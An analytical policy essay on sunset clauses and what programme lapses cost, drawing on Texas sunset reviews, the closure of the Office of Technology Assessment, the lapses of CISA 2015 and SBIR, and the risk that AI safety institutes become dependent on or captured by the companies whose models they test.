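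The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission credits the sunset process with $1.1bn in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission. These figures rest largely on official forecasts of each change's costs and savings. The total rose from $1bn to $1.1bn in 2025 because the commission added a net saving of about $135m that it expected over the next five years. One change, which requires the prison system to place inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster, is forecast to save more than that net total. The changes will cost the state about $1.8m over the first two years, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). The forecasts may be right, but the commission counts the savings before anyone can check them, and some of the changes might have happened without a sunset review.

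The claimed return also fell, from $42.50 per dollar in 2001 to about $27 in 2009. Over those eight years, the estimated savings rose by about $64m and the cost of the reviews by about $12m, so each extra dollar brought in roughly $5.50. That is still a good return if the estimates are right, but the decline suggests the early reviews found the easiest savings.

### Other states' results

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), a Mercatus Center study, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. The states ended 104 (21 per cent) of the boards or laws they reviewed. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, largely because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 per cent. Four of the 11 states ended none.

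The years differ from state to state, and the study had no comparison group of similar boards without a sunset date, so it can't show how many of the 104 would have closed anyway. Some closures were also modest. Maryland terminated its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal and had too few licensees to cover its costs, and replaced it with a committee under the nursing board.

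If sunset laws removed a lot of waste, states that have them might spend less. Baugus and Bose report that Jonathan Waller tested this and found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less per person, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt sunset laws and then cut their spending to about the level of other states, which would hide a real effect.

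A newer study, Jones and Quandt (2025), found more encouraging results. It used data from 1963 to 2022 to compare states after they adopted a sunset law with states that had none. Sunsets on agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied a lot between states, as Quandt explains in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Quandt is research director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that has promoted the findings. The study is better designed to detect an effect than a count of closures, but a statewide gain doesn't show whether the legislature closed the right agencies.

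### Federal agencies die more often than people think

Most federal agencies have no sunset date, so their history helps show what a deadline would add. Political scientists long believed that agencies hardly ever closed. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of 421 agencies, only 27 had ended, all of them from the 1923 group, or about 15 per cent of that group.

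Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite view. He listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended by the close of 1997. (The article prints 62 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither of his snapshots, so he missed short-lived agencies. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those may be less durable.

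Lewis and Kaufman also counted different things as the death of an agency. Lewis treated an agency as ended if it had changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. Libgober (2020) points out that a looser test like Kaufman's will find more continuity. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Organisations can therefore end often even if the government rarely gives up a function. Lewis's rule doesn't count a simple change of name or a transfer of the whole body as a death, so he would count Britain's AI Security Institute as alive after both.

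Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher in any year when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, which matters for the British and American AI safety institutes because neither has a statutory basis.

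His estimates also imply that agencies designed to be temporary closed at more than three times the rate of others. This is some evidence that governments can follow through on plans to close temporary bodies. But many of these bodies, unlike one that tests new AI models, had a job with a natural end. The Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, sold off the assets of failed savings banks.

The model did not measure whether an agency was doing useful work. It shows that agencies close after political change, and an agency whose opponents win an election may be useless or excellent. Outside support can matter as much as political change. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compared four federal agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science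 and technology. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article attributes this partly to the strong network of groups around it.

### The dangerous years

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises and then falls. An older theory held that the risk is highest when an agency is new and falls as it gains supporters. In Carpenter and Lewis's account, politicians can't tell at first whether a new agency works well, because they learn mainly from rare and conspicuous failures. They wait, because closing it is costly and nearly impossible to undo. After a few years they know enough to close the bad agencies, and those that survive this period look safer.

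They tested this on 395 of the agencies, of which 227 had ended, and found that the risk of an agency ending rose and then fell. The risk peaked at about year five in their most flexible model, but they couldn't statistically distinguish year five from year two, and their other models placed the peak between years five and twelve. "About five years" is therefore a fair estimate, but with a wide margin of error. The British and American institutes, each three years old, are in or near this period.

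Carpenter and Lewis also found that the government closed fewer agencies when the budget deficit was high. A deficit $100bn smaller was associated with a closure rate roughly 50% higher. They attribute this to the upfront cost of closing an agency, in severance pay, disruption and favours to its supporters, which a government short of cash can't easily afford. A budget crisis may therefore not lead ministers to close weak institutes.

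The learning theory assumes that failures become visible. An agency that runs savings banks badly will eventually cause a scandal, but a testing institute's mistakes can stay hidden. Politicians could therefore learn little about the institute in five years unless somebody investigates it.

### A chance to learn or a chance to lobby?

Supporters of temporary laws say that an end date makes legislators review them. Gersen, a legal scholar, points out that American legislatures have used temporary laws since colonial times, and argues that they help legislators gather information. Legislators can act on a new problem with the little they know, and decide again when they know more. They also keep more power over the executive, because a permanent law stays in force until they can agree to repeal it. Manns (2025) notes in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* that officials must estimate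 a regulation's costs and benefits in advance, relying on many assumptions, although far more information is available once it is in force.

An end date alone doesn't produce that information. Sofia Ranchordás, who has written on both sunset clauses and experimental legislation, stresses that an experimental law should be designed so that someone can evaluate its effects, for instance by applying it to only some people or places at first. In the New Jersey negative income tax experiment, the government gave a new form of welfare to a sample of people for a few years, then ended it, which gave economists usable data. By that standard most sunset clauses are poor experiments, because the law applies to everyone and nobody plans a comparison.

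Critics think the renewal date mainly attracts lobbyists. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, has argued that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect support from the same businesses each time the breaks are about to expire. A permanent tax break would give them only one such opportunity. The Texas process has a similar weakness. The bill that continues an agency more or less has to pass, which makes it a good place to attach other people's requests. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used these bills to expand government.

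Baugus and Bose initially expected to find that legislators used sunset reviews mostly to extract favours. They looked for signs of this in how states choose their review committees. Of 25 states with enough information, five had a committee more partisan than the legislature, four involved the legislature's leaders, and only one did both. These indicators are crude, since a balanced committee can still accept donations, but they were enough to change Baugus and Bose's minds.

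Their preferred explanation is bargaining. Legislators can threaten to cut the funding of an agency that ignores them, but a small agency sits inside a large department, and few people believe they would defund the whole department. A sunset date lets them threaten one agency at a time. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that under sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". Texas once let its dental licensing board expire when the board couldn't reach a compromise that legislators liked, and other boards presumably noticed.

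This bargaining power would be useful to a Congress that now funds its AI safety institute through a bill thousands of times larger than the institute's budget, but it could also be used for bad purposes. AI developers will probably be among the best-organised witnesses at any hearing on renewal, and they could support the institute on condition that it tested or published less. A review with published findings would at least make such a condition easier to notice.

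### The review and the deadline

In Texas, an agency faces a thorough review and a threat of abolition together, so it is hard to tell which of them leads to reform. Since 2001 the legislature has passed 80 per cent of the commission's recommended changes to the law. It may have done so because the recommendations were good or because they were in a bill that had to pass to keep the agency open.

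Some evidence suggests that the review can achieve something without the deadline. In the 2025 round, the commission issued 106 management directives, which need no new law, alongside 100 changes to statutes. It used some of the directives to tell four river authorities, which face no threat of abolition, to improve their planning and contracting. The commission had less leverage over them than over an agency that needed a renewal bill, so it would be worth checking how many directives each group carried out.

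Georgia, Indiana and Kansas kept evaluating their agencies after removing automatic termination, according to McMurtry, so they could be compared with Texas, which kept the deadline. If their agencies improved as much as those in Texas, the deadline would be adding little. Neither Kearney's survey nor the study by Baugus and Bose makes this comparison. Legislators who have used the process mostly believe that the threat of termination matters, but they are better placed to know whether agencies respond to them than whether the public is better off.

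The deadline does seem to get a review onto a busy legislature's timetable. It also forces a decision on a body that few people oppose or support, which might otherwise continue for decades. But a deadline doesn't help legislators judge which bodies to close, and the states that tended to give up were those that set deadlines without enough staff to do the reviews. The evidence from the states therefore offers little support for a sunset date without a review, like the one in H.R. 9363.

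A good review of an AI safety institute would also be harder to staff than a review of a lottery. The Texas commission examines about 22 bodies every two years, so its staff get plenty of practice, and anyone can understand most of what they look at. A country would review its one AI safety institute perhaps once in five years, and some of the institute's most important tests are secret. The reviewers would need security clearance and enough technical skill to judge the tests, and most people with that skill work for the institute, for the evaluators who might replace it or for the companies it examines.

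## What is lost when support stops suddenly?

A government that closes a useful body by mistake can in principle reopen it, so the harm depends on how much of it remains. Congress stopped funding its own technology advisers in 1995 and has not resumed. On 30 September 2025 it let a cybersecurity law and a large research grant programme expire, although both had broad bipartisan support.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

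Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it wouldn't have to rely on the executive branch for advice about technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, credits OTA with about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In fiscal 1995, OTA had $21.3m and could employ up to 143 staff, in addition to many contractors. Congress then gave it $3.6m to close, and its funding ended in February 1996.

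The people who closed OTA had serious arguments. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, said OTA had "done a good job" but that Congress could get the same work from two of its other agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's reports generally took 18 months or longer. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised its quality controls but accused one division of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defence plan. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later replied that the office had been right to say the technology wouldn't work.

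Senator Daniel Inouye argued that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the other agencies would probably face cuts or extra duties of their own. The plan most likely to have kept a team together was Representative Amo Houghton's compromise, which would have cut 50 of 190 jobs, reduced the budget from $22m to $15m and moved the remaining analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Senate appropriators recorded that the House had adopted a transfer, but they objected that it would harm the research service, and it never became law.

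Congress left OTA's founding law in force, so legally it could revive the office with little more than an appropriation. But it would have to appoint a new board and director, hire analysts and find them offices. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment to provide $2.5m. In 2019 it approved $6m, about 18 per cent of the office's last full budget adjusted for inflation, but the final spending law left the money out.

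Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributed that defeat largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening the existing agencies. But members of the review panel said they hadn't evaluated a revival, because Congress had already chosen GAO for the work. One of them, Michael McCord, said that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". Congress's earlier refusals had become a reason not to recommend a revival.

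GAO filled the gap slowly. It opened a technology centre in 2000, published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 by April 2020, or fewer than one a year. OTA's 750 documents included many shorter papers, so the totals aren't directly comparable. In 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, GAO set up a larger science team with 49 staff and a plan to grow to as many as 140, close to OTA's old limit. Critics still complained that GAO's reports offered few policy options.

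It is harder to show that Congress made worse laws as a result. Requests for reports from the National Academies, which also advise the government on science, rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, but returned to the usual level by 2001–02. Perhaps the Academies were too slow or expensive, or Congress didn't want much more advice. Congress also had fewer people to read the advice, since committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. The closure may therefore have done less harm than OTA's admirers believe, but the other agencies did not take over its work promptly.

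Revival is possible but can take many years, even for a small institution. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress didn't restart it until 2009, with $1.5m.

### A cybersecurity law with four expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. A bank that spots a malicious website can report it to the government or rival banks without risking an antitrust case, and the warning is exempt from public disclosure laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) predicted that without these protections companies might share less, leaving the government unaware of threats. Because the law mainly provides legal certainty, its expiry is a fairly good test of what happens to trust when support is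 in doubt.

The law expired under its ten-year sunset clause during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, after a six-week lapse, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). An act signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September and retroactively covered the earlier gap (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

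The evidence about what companies did is mixed. Two weeks into the first lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) cited industry sources who said legal checks were slowing information sharing with the government. Near the end of October, *Companies still sharing US cyberthreat intel despite lapse of liability law* (Hughes, 2025) found that companies were still sharing and hoped for a quick renewal. Both accounts could be right, since companies can share more slowly without stopping.

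AEI's *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, a commentary calling for immediate renewal, went much further, claiming that the government had been cut off from essential information and that rebuilding trust would take months or more. The first claim is hard to reconcile with what Hughes found, and the second was a forecast.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share such warnings, hadn't seen "too much change" a year after the first lapse. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That loss is hard to detect because a company that never joins doesn't reduce the number already taking part. An AI safety institute could have the same problem. Developers already working with it might continue through a lapse, while a new developer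 might decide not to begin.

Some things survived the expiry. The Department of Homeland Security planned to keep its automated warning system running even if the law lapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, advised clients that information they had shared before the expiry was still protected. A company could therefore share a warning in August 2025 without worrying that the warning would lose its protection in October. H.R. 9363 gives no such assurance to companies that work with CAISI.

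### Six months without new research grants

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires 11 federal agencies to reserve 3.2 per cent of their outside research spending for small firms. A sister programme funds joint projects between small firms and research institutions. Together they awarded about $5.1bn in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

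Unlike OTA, which kept its legal authority but lost its funding, the SBIR and STTR programmes lost their authority while much of their money sat unused. Agencies stopped issuing new awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026) put the frozen funding at billions of dollars. BioCentury's *Congress revives SBIR funding, creates new large award* (2026) described the lapse as the first sustained interruption since SBIR began in 1982. It lasted about six and a half months, until 13 April 2026.

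The programme didn't restart all at once when the president signed the reauthorization. In June, *NSF Deploys $250 Million to Restart Small-Business Innovation Funding* (Corbeels, 2026) reported that the NSF had relaunched its part. At the end of that month, *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026) described the Air Force Research Laboratory as awarding contracts again. Some applicants therefore probably waited eight months or more.

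AIP reported that the lapse left many applicants and existing award holders uncertain about the future. None of these accounts gives the number of firms that closed or researchers who left, and an average delay would be a poor measure of the damage. A firm with eight months' cash would survive a six-month gap and finish its project late, but one with four months' cash might close before its next award. The firms with the least cash are also likely to need the programme most. An evaluator that depended on a single government grant would be just as vulnerable to a funding gap.

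The new law runs to 30 September 2031. It requires agencies to check applicants more thoroughly for foreign security risks and, when they reject a firm on those grounds, to explain why as fully as secrecy allows. From fiscal 2027, agencies must also limit how many proposals each firm can submit. Agencies with larger programmes may make awards of up to $30m to firms that have already won a development grant, if the firms match the money dollar for dollar from other sources.

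### What money can't quickly replace

A closed AI safety institute would probably lose its team first, because staff would have little reason to wait and see whether it reopened. The government could hire replacements, but they would need time to learn to work together, and those testing models for weapons-related knowledge would need security clearances, which a larger budget can't speed up by much. OTA's history is good evidence that a research team is slow to rebuild, though Congress never tried very hard to rebuild OTA's.

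The institute's agreements with developers would also be difficult to replace. A new body would have to renegotiate access to unreleased models with each company, whose lawyers might be more cautious after what happened to the last agreement. It is somewhat reassuring that many companies kept sharing warnings after the cyber law's protection lapsed. But those companies benefit from each other's warnings, whereas a developer that submits a model for testing may get back only a list of faults.

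An archive can preserve old test results if the confidentiality agreements allow it. But when testing stops, an institution permanently loses the chance to test some models before their release, and developers may have withdrawn those models by the time testing resumes. A six-month gap could leave a permanent hole in the record of how quickly a dangerous ability was improving.

Published work survives much better. Holt said in 2006 that many OTA reports were still useful, more than ten years after the office closed. Founding laws can survive too, and so can computing plans. Britain, for example, cancelled a supercomputer project and later revived it.

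The longer an institute would take to rebuild, the surer a government should be that it is useless before closing it. Suppose keeping a useless institute wastes 50 before the next review, and losing a useful one costs 50 a year. If the government could restore the institute in a year, the two mistakes would cost the same, and it would need to be only 50 per cent sure. If rebuilding took five years, the mistaken closure would cost 250. The earlier formula, *C*/(*K* + *C*), then gives 250/300, so the government should be more than 83 per cent sure. Keeping staff and records together during a pause would lower that threshold by making a mistake easier to undo.

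### How one opponent can end a popular programme

Congress chose to close OTA, but neither lapse in 2025 came from a vote to end the programme. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew the cyber law until 2035. The House approved the small-business programmes by 345 votes to 41, and the Senate passed them by voice vote, according to IEDC's *Congress Reauthorizes the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)* (2026).

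Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber law. He wants to add a provision barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. That may be a good idea, but it has little to do with companies warning each other about attacks. Paul objects to the past conduct of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the law. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the two. Trump administration officials have asked Congress for a simple extension.

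Because the law has a sunset, Paul can end it just by stopping a renewal from reaching a vote. Without a sunset, he would need majorities in both chambers, and normally the president's signature, to repeal it. Suppose the law is worth 10 to its supporters and the amendment would reduce that to 4. They would reject the amendment in a separate vote, but they might accept it if the alternative was losing the law. Paul's bargaining power as chairman comes from caring less about a lapse than they do.

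So far the supporters have avoided that choice by putting short extensions into funding bills. This limits Paul's power, but it also means the law can lapse whenever Congress fails to agree on a budget. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of that bill included one, but the Senate version didn't.

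A president can also delay a renewal. Congress passed the small-business bill on 17 March 2026, but President Trump didn't sign it until 13 April. The White House never explained the delay, according to MeriTalk.

An AI safety institute would have the same weakness if its law expired on a fixed date. A developer could stop the testing without convincing Congress that the tests were useless. It might need to persuade only one committee chair to delay the renewal bill, and the chair could give some other reason for the delay.

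### Does the threat of a lapse force reform?

Supporters of strict deadlines can reply that Congress puts off difficult decisions until it has to make them. Their best example is the small-business programmes. Before the lapse, legislators disagreed about foreign influence, which firms should qualify and how to get inventions to market. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate small business committee eventually compromised, and the new law contains real changes. If the programmes had been permanent, the argument might have gone on for years.

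But the Senate passed the compromise five months after the programmes expired, so if pressure produced the reforms, it came from the actual lapse rather than the threat of one. It is also unclear how much of the agreement needed any pressure, since both sides wanted the programmes to continue and might have settled during a temporary extension.

The cyber law is worse evidence that the threat of expiry gets laws updated, because Congress still hasn't updated it after four expiry dates and two lapses. Daniel thinks the law should cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses an AI model's answers to train a copy. He said the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He wants Congress to renew the present law unchanged for a medium term to give legislators time to write a better one.

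A threat works best when it falls on people who can make the change. A Texas agency facing abolition can improve its own management. But when an argument between senators held up research grants, the financial pressure fell on the small firms waiting for the money rather than on the senators. The firms had payrolls to meet and couldn't settle the argument.

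## How does a safety institute become dependent on the companies it tests?

A safety institute can stay open and still lose much of its value if the companies it tests control something it can't work without. An institute is dependent when it relies on one source for money, staff, data or model access, and that source can withdraw what it provides. Capture happens when a public body's work steadily shifts to favour the interests of those it examines. Dependence makes capture easier, but a dependent institute may still report exactly what it finds.

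### What would prove capture?

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they care about it more than anyone else does. If a rule costs each of 10 million customers £1 and brings five companies £2m each, every company will lobby for it and hardly any customers will fight it. In one test, Stigler found that American states with more trucks on their farms tended to set higher truck weight limits in the 1930s.

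The theory makes it easy to suspect capture almost anywhere. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposes a stricter standard of proof. An accuser should first say what the public interest required, in terms that could be proved wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about. When British ministers dropped the AI Security Institute's work on bias in 2025, some developers may have been pleased, but a critic alleging capture would still have to show that developers sought the change.

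Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the body, from weak capture, where the body still does more good than harm. Strong capture is a reason to close or replace an institute, and weak capture is a reason to repair it.

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), relies on expert opinion. Kevin Wei and three colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 17 AI policy experts, focusing on the United States. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments work on. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence on academics, and nine mentioned the control of information. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing rules.

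These counts show which channels well-placed people notice, but a channel that 15 people mention isn't necessarily more harmful than one that nine mention. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field, and the interviews couldn't establish whether the companies changed any particular policy. The study is most useful for identifying channels to investigate.

### Access that somebody else can withdraw

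The British institute has no legal right to see companies' models, so it relies on memoranda such as the one the government signed with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models for 36 months. It is not legally binding, so Google could stop sharing models at any time without breaking a contract.

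The weakness of this arrangement became obvious at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute before a release. OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model the same week.

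On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an American official whose explanation began "Because they're American companies". The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

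Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days until access returned, measured from Politico's report to the news of the reversal on 11 October. By then American organisations had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for about five weeks.

This episode clearly shows dependence, but it is a poor example of capture. The institute lost work that the public needed, but the pressure came from a foreign government, and nothing suggests that either company was trying to soften the tests. Reviewers who looked only for company influence would have missed the dependence. Narayan, the AI minister, said afterwards that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

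If the institute lost all early access, it could still test open models, which anyone may download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so testing open models would show roughly what the best models could do half a year before. That would help with long-term research, but it would be too late to warn a hospital about an attack that a new model had just made possible.

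A company can gain influence over an institute without refusing it access. An institute that expects to need access to the company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody asks it to. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a mild report could also mean that the model was fairly safe.

### Who decides what the public learns?

The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It gives companies the results of its attacks on their models so that they can fix the faults. Secrecy is sensible for a finding like the working anthrax recipe that the institute's testers extracted from one chatbot, but it could also hide a finding that is merely embarrassing.

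The Google memorandum has no clause about publication. It doesn't give the company a veto, but it doesn't promise that the institute may publish over an objection either. In practice, a company that can end the relationship at will has some say over publication without needing a written right. (The American House bill would give companies that right in law.)

Companies also control information by withholding it. The Star reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how developers train their best models. The researchers can find that a safeguard fails, but they may have to rely on the developer to tell them why and whether a proposed repair addresses the cause.

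Joint research can influence the institute's agenda too. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its work with the institute as focusing on areas where the company's expertise can help, including the emotional effects of AI and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Both are worth studying, but an institute that chose its subjects this way for several years would learn most about the problems that developers already liked working on.

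### Staff who come from the industry and go back

An institute that tests advanced models needs people who know how developers build them, and many of those people have worked for a developer. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before becoming the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer in 2023, as Markson notes in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. The institute also advertises that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

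AI companies can attract the institute's staff with much higher pay. Apart from senior leaders, employees at the institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and some have turned down company packages worth millions. An employee who hopes to accept such an offer later may avoid making enemies. James Kwak, a law professor who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, described a less deliberate process that he called cultural capture. Officials come to share an industry's assumptions because they respect its people and mix with them, so they can favour it while sincerely trying to serve the public.

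The prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher, because finding serious faults shows off their skill. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Overall, the results were consistent with lawyers pursuing cases harder to impress future employers, though some subgroups seemed to go easier. A red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, probably has similar incentives, but a manager who decides whether to publish the results may not.

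The British government has taken some conflicts of interest seriously. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the original taskforce in June 2023, had been an early investor in Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his stake at its June 2023 value, regardless of the price at the time of sale. Without that fixed price, he could have profited from the success of a company he was helping to examine. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900bn. A £10,000 stake that grew at that rate would be worth more than £2m, before allowing for dilution from any new shares.

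Hogarth's three main conditions also barred him from purchasing decisions where he had an interest and from sharing confidential information. They didn't limit what job he could take next, though other rules on former officials might. That gap matters more now that Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became the institute, has joined Anthropic. He moved in September 2026 to run its relations with governments outside North America, and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research agency that buys Anthropic's services.

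ARIA's parent department had approved Matt Clifford's holding a job at Anthropic while he chaired the agency, with a promise that he would step back from business where he had a conflict. Under pressure from MPs, he announced within five days that he would leave ARIA, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody accused him of acting improperly. But MPs thought the conflict was plainly unacceptable after the department had judged it manageable, so an institute probably shouldn't leave such judgements to its parent ministry alone.

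### Company credits and the AI Biosecurity Lab

The British institute gets its budget from taxpayers, but the new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely far more on companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), on top of £100m from the government, OpenAI will give £100m in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support.

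If all the promised support arrives, the two companies will supply two-thirds of the lab's announced resources, none of it in cash. A credit worth £1 at list price may cost the company much less to provide, and the lab can't use it to pay a biologist or buy a rival's service. If the lab's researchers spend three years building their tools around the donors' models, switching to others will be expensive even if the memorandum or contract allows it.

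The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. The danger is therefore smaller than it would be at a second safety institute, because the lab won't mainly be judging its donors' products. Companies with the best models may also be the only ones able to offer what it needs. But its remit includes biological risks that AI creates. If its scientists found that a donor's model gave an amateur dangerous help, they would have to report a fault in a product their own work depended on.

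The government described the lab as independent but published no rules for that situation. It also didn't say how it would value the credits, when they would expire or what would happen if a company withdrew. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the announcement named no director, site or start date and gave no period for the £100m. The government still has time to settle the terms and should do so before the lab hires people whose jobs depend on the donations.

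The exit terms for the public money need particular care because that money was meant to limit the lab's dependence on the companies. If the government stopped paying after its £100m, even as part of a planned exit, and the companies continued, a lab that had been one-third public would become almost entirely dependent on them. The government hopes philanthropists will contribute as well, but their money would help only if it arrived in time and the lab could spend it on salaries.

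### What cooperation has achieved

The institute can reply that it has learned more through goodwill than any British law would have allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. The institute released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this voluntary work: informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems.

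The institute's testers have also found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and they broke the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Strong capture would be very hard to argue on this evidence, because a thoroughly captured institute would be very unlikely to look for such flaws.

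The evidence is less useful for judging weak capture, because a developer generally wants to hear about a fault that it can quietly fix before launch. A harder test would be a finding that a developer badly wanted to keep from the public, such as evidence that a model needed another three months of work. Reviewers of the institute should ask for the files on such disagreements, including the staff's first draft and the version the institute released.

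### Drug-review fees and the five-year bargain

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, has taken money from the drug industry for over thirty years. By the late 1980s its reviews often took more than two years, and it lacked the staff to speed them up. Companies agreed to pay if the money went to hiring reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge them, and the agency committed to deadlines. Under the first agreement, it aimed to decide most of the urgent applications within six months and most of the ordinary ones within twelve.

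The fees that drug companies pay the FDA lapse every five years unless Congress renews them, and the current terms run to the end of September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new performance goals with the industry and sends them to Congress. The FDA can't easily walk away from these negotiations, because the fees pay for a large part of its drug-review staff and a lapse would force it to prepare layoffs. Each renewal therefore gives companies a chance to ask for faster decisions or more meetings with reviewers, and lets legislators attach other changes to a bill that nearly everyone wants to pass.

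The 1997 renewal law confirmed that the FDA could approve some drugs on the basis of one good trial with supporting evidence. But after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, the 2007 renewal law gave the agency new powers to demand safety studies and label changes after approval. A renewal deadline helps whichever side has public support and a prepared proposal, which isn't always the industry.

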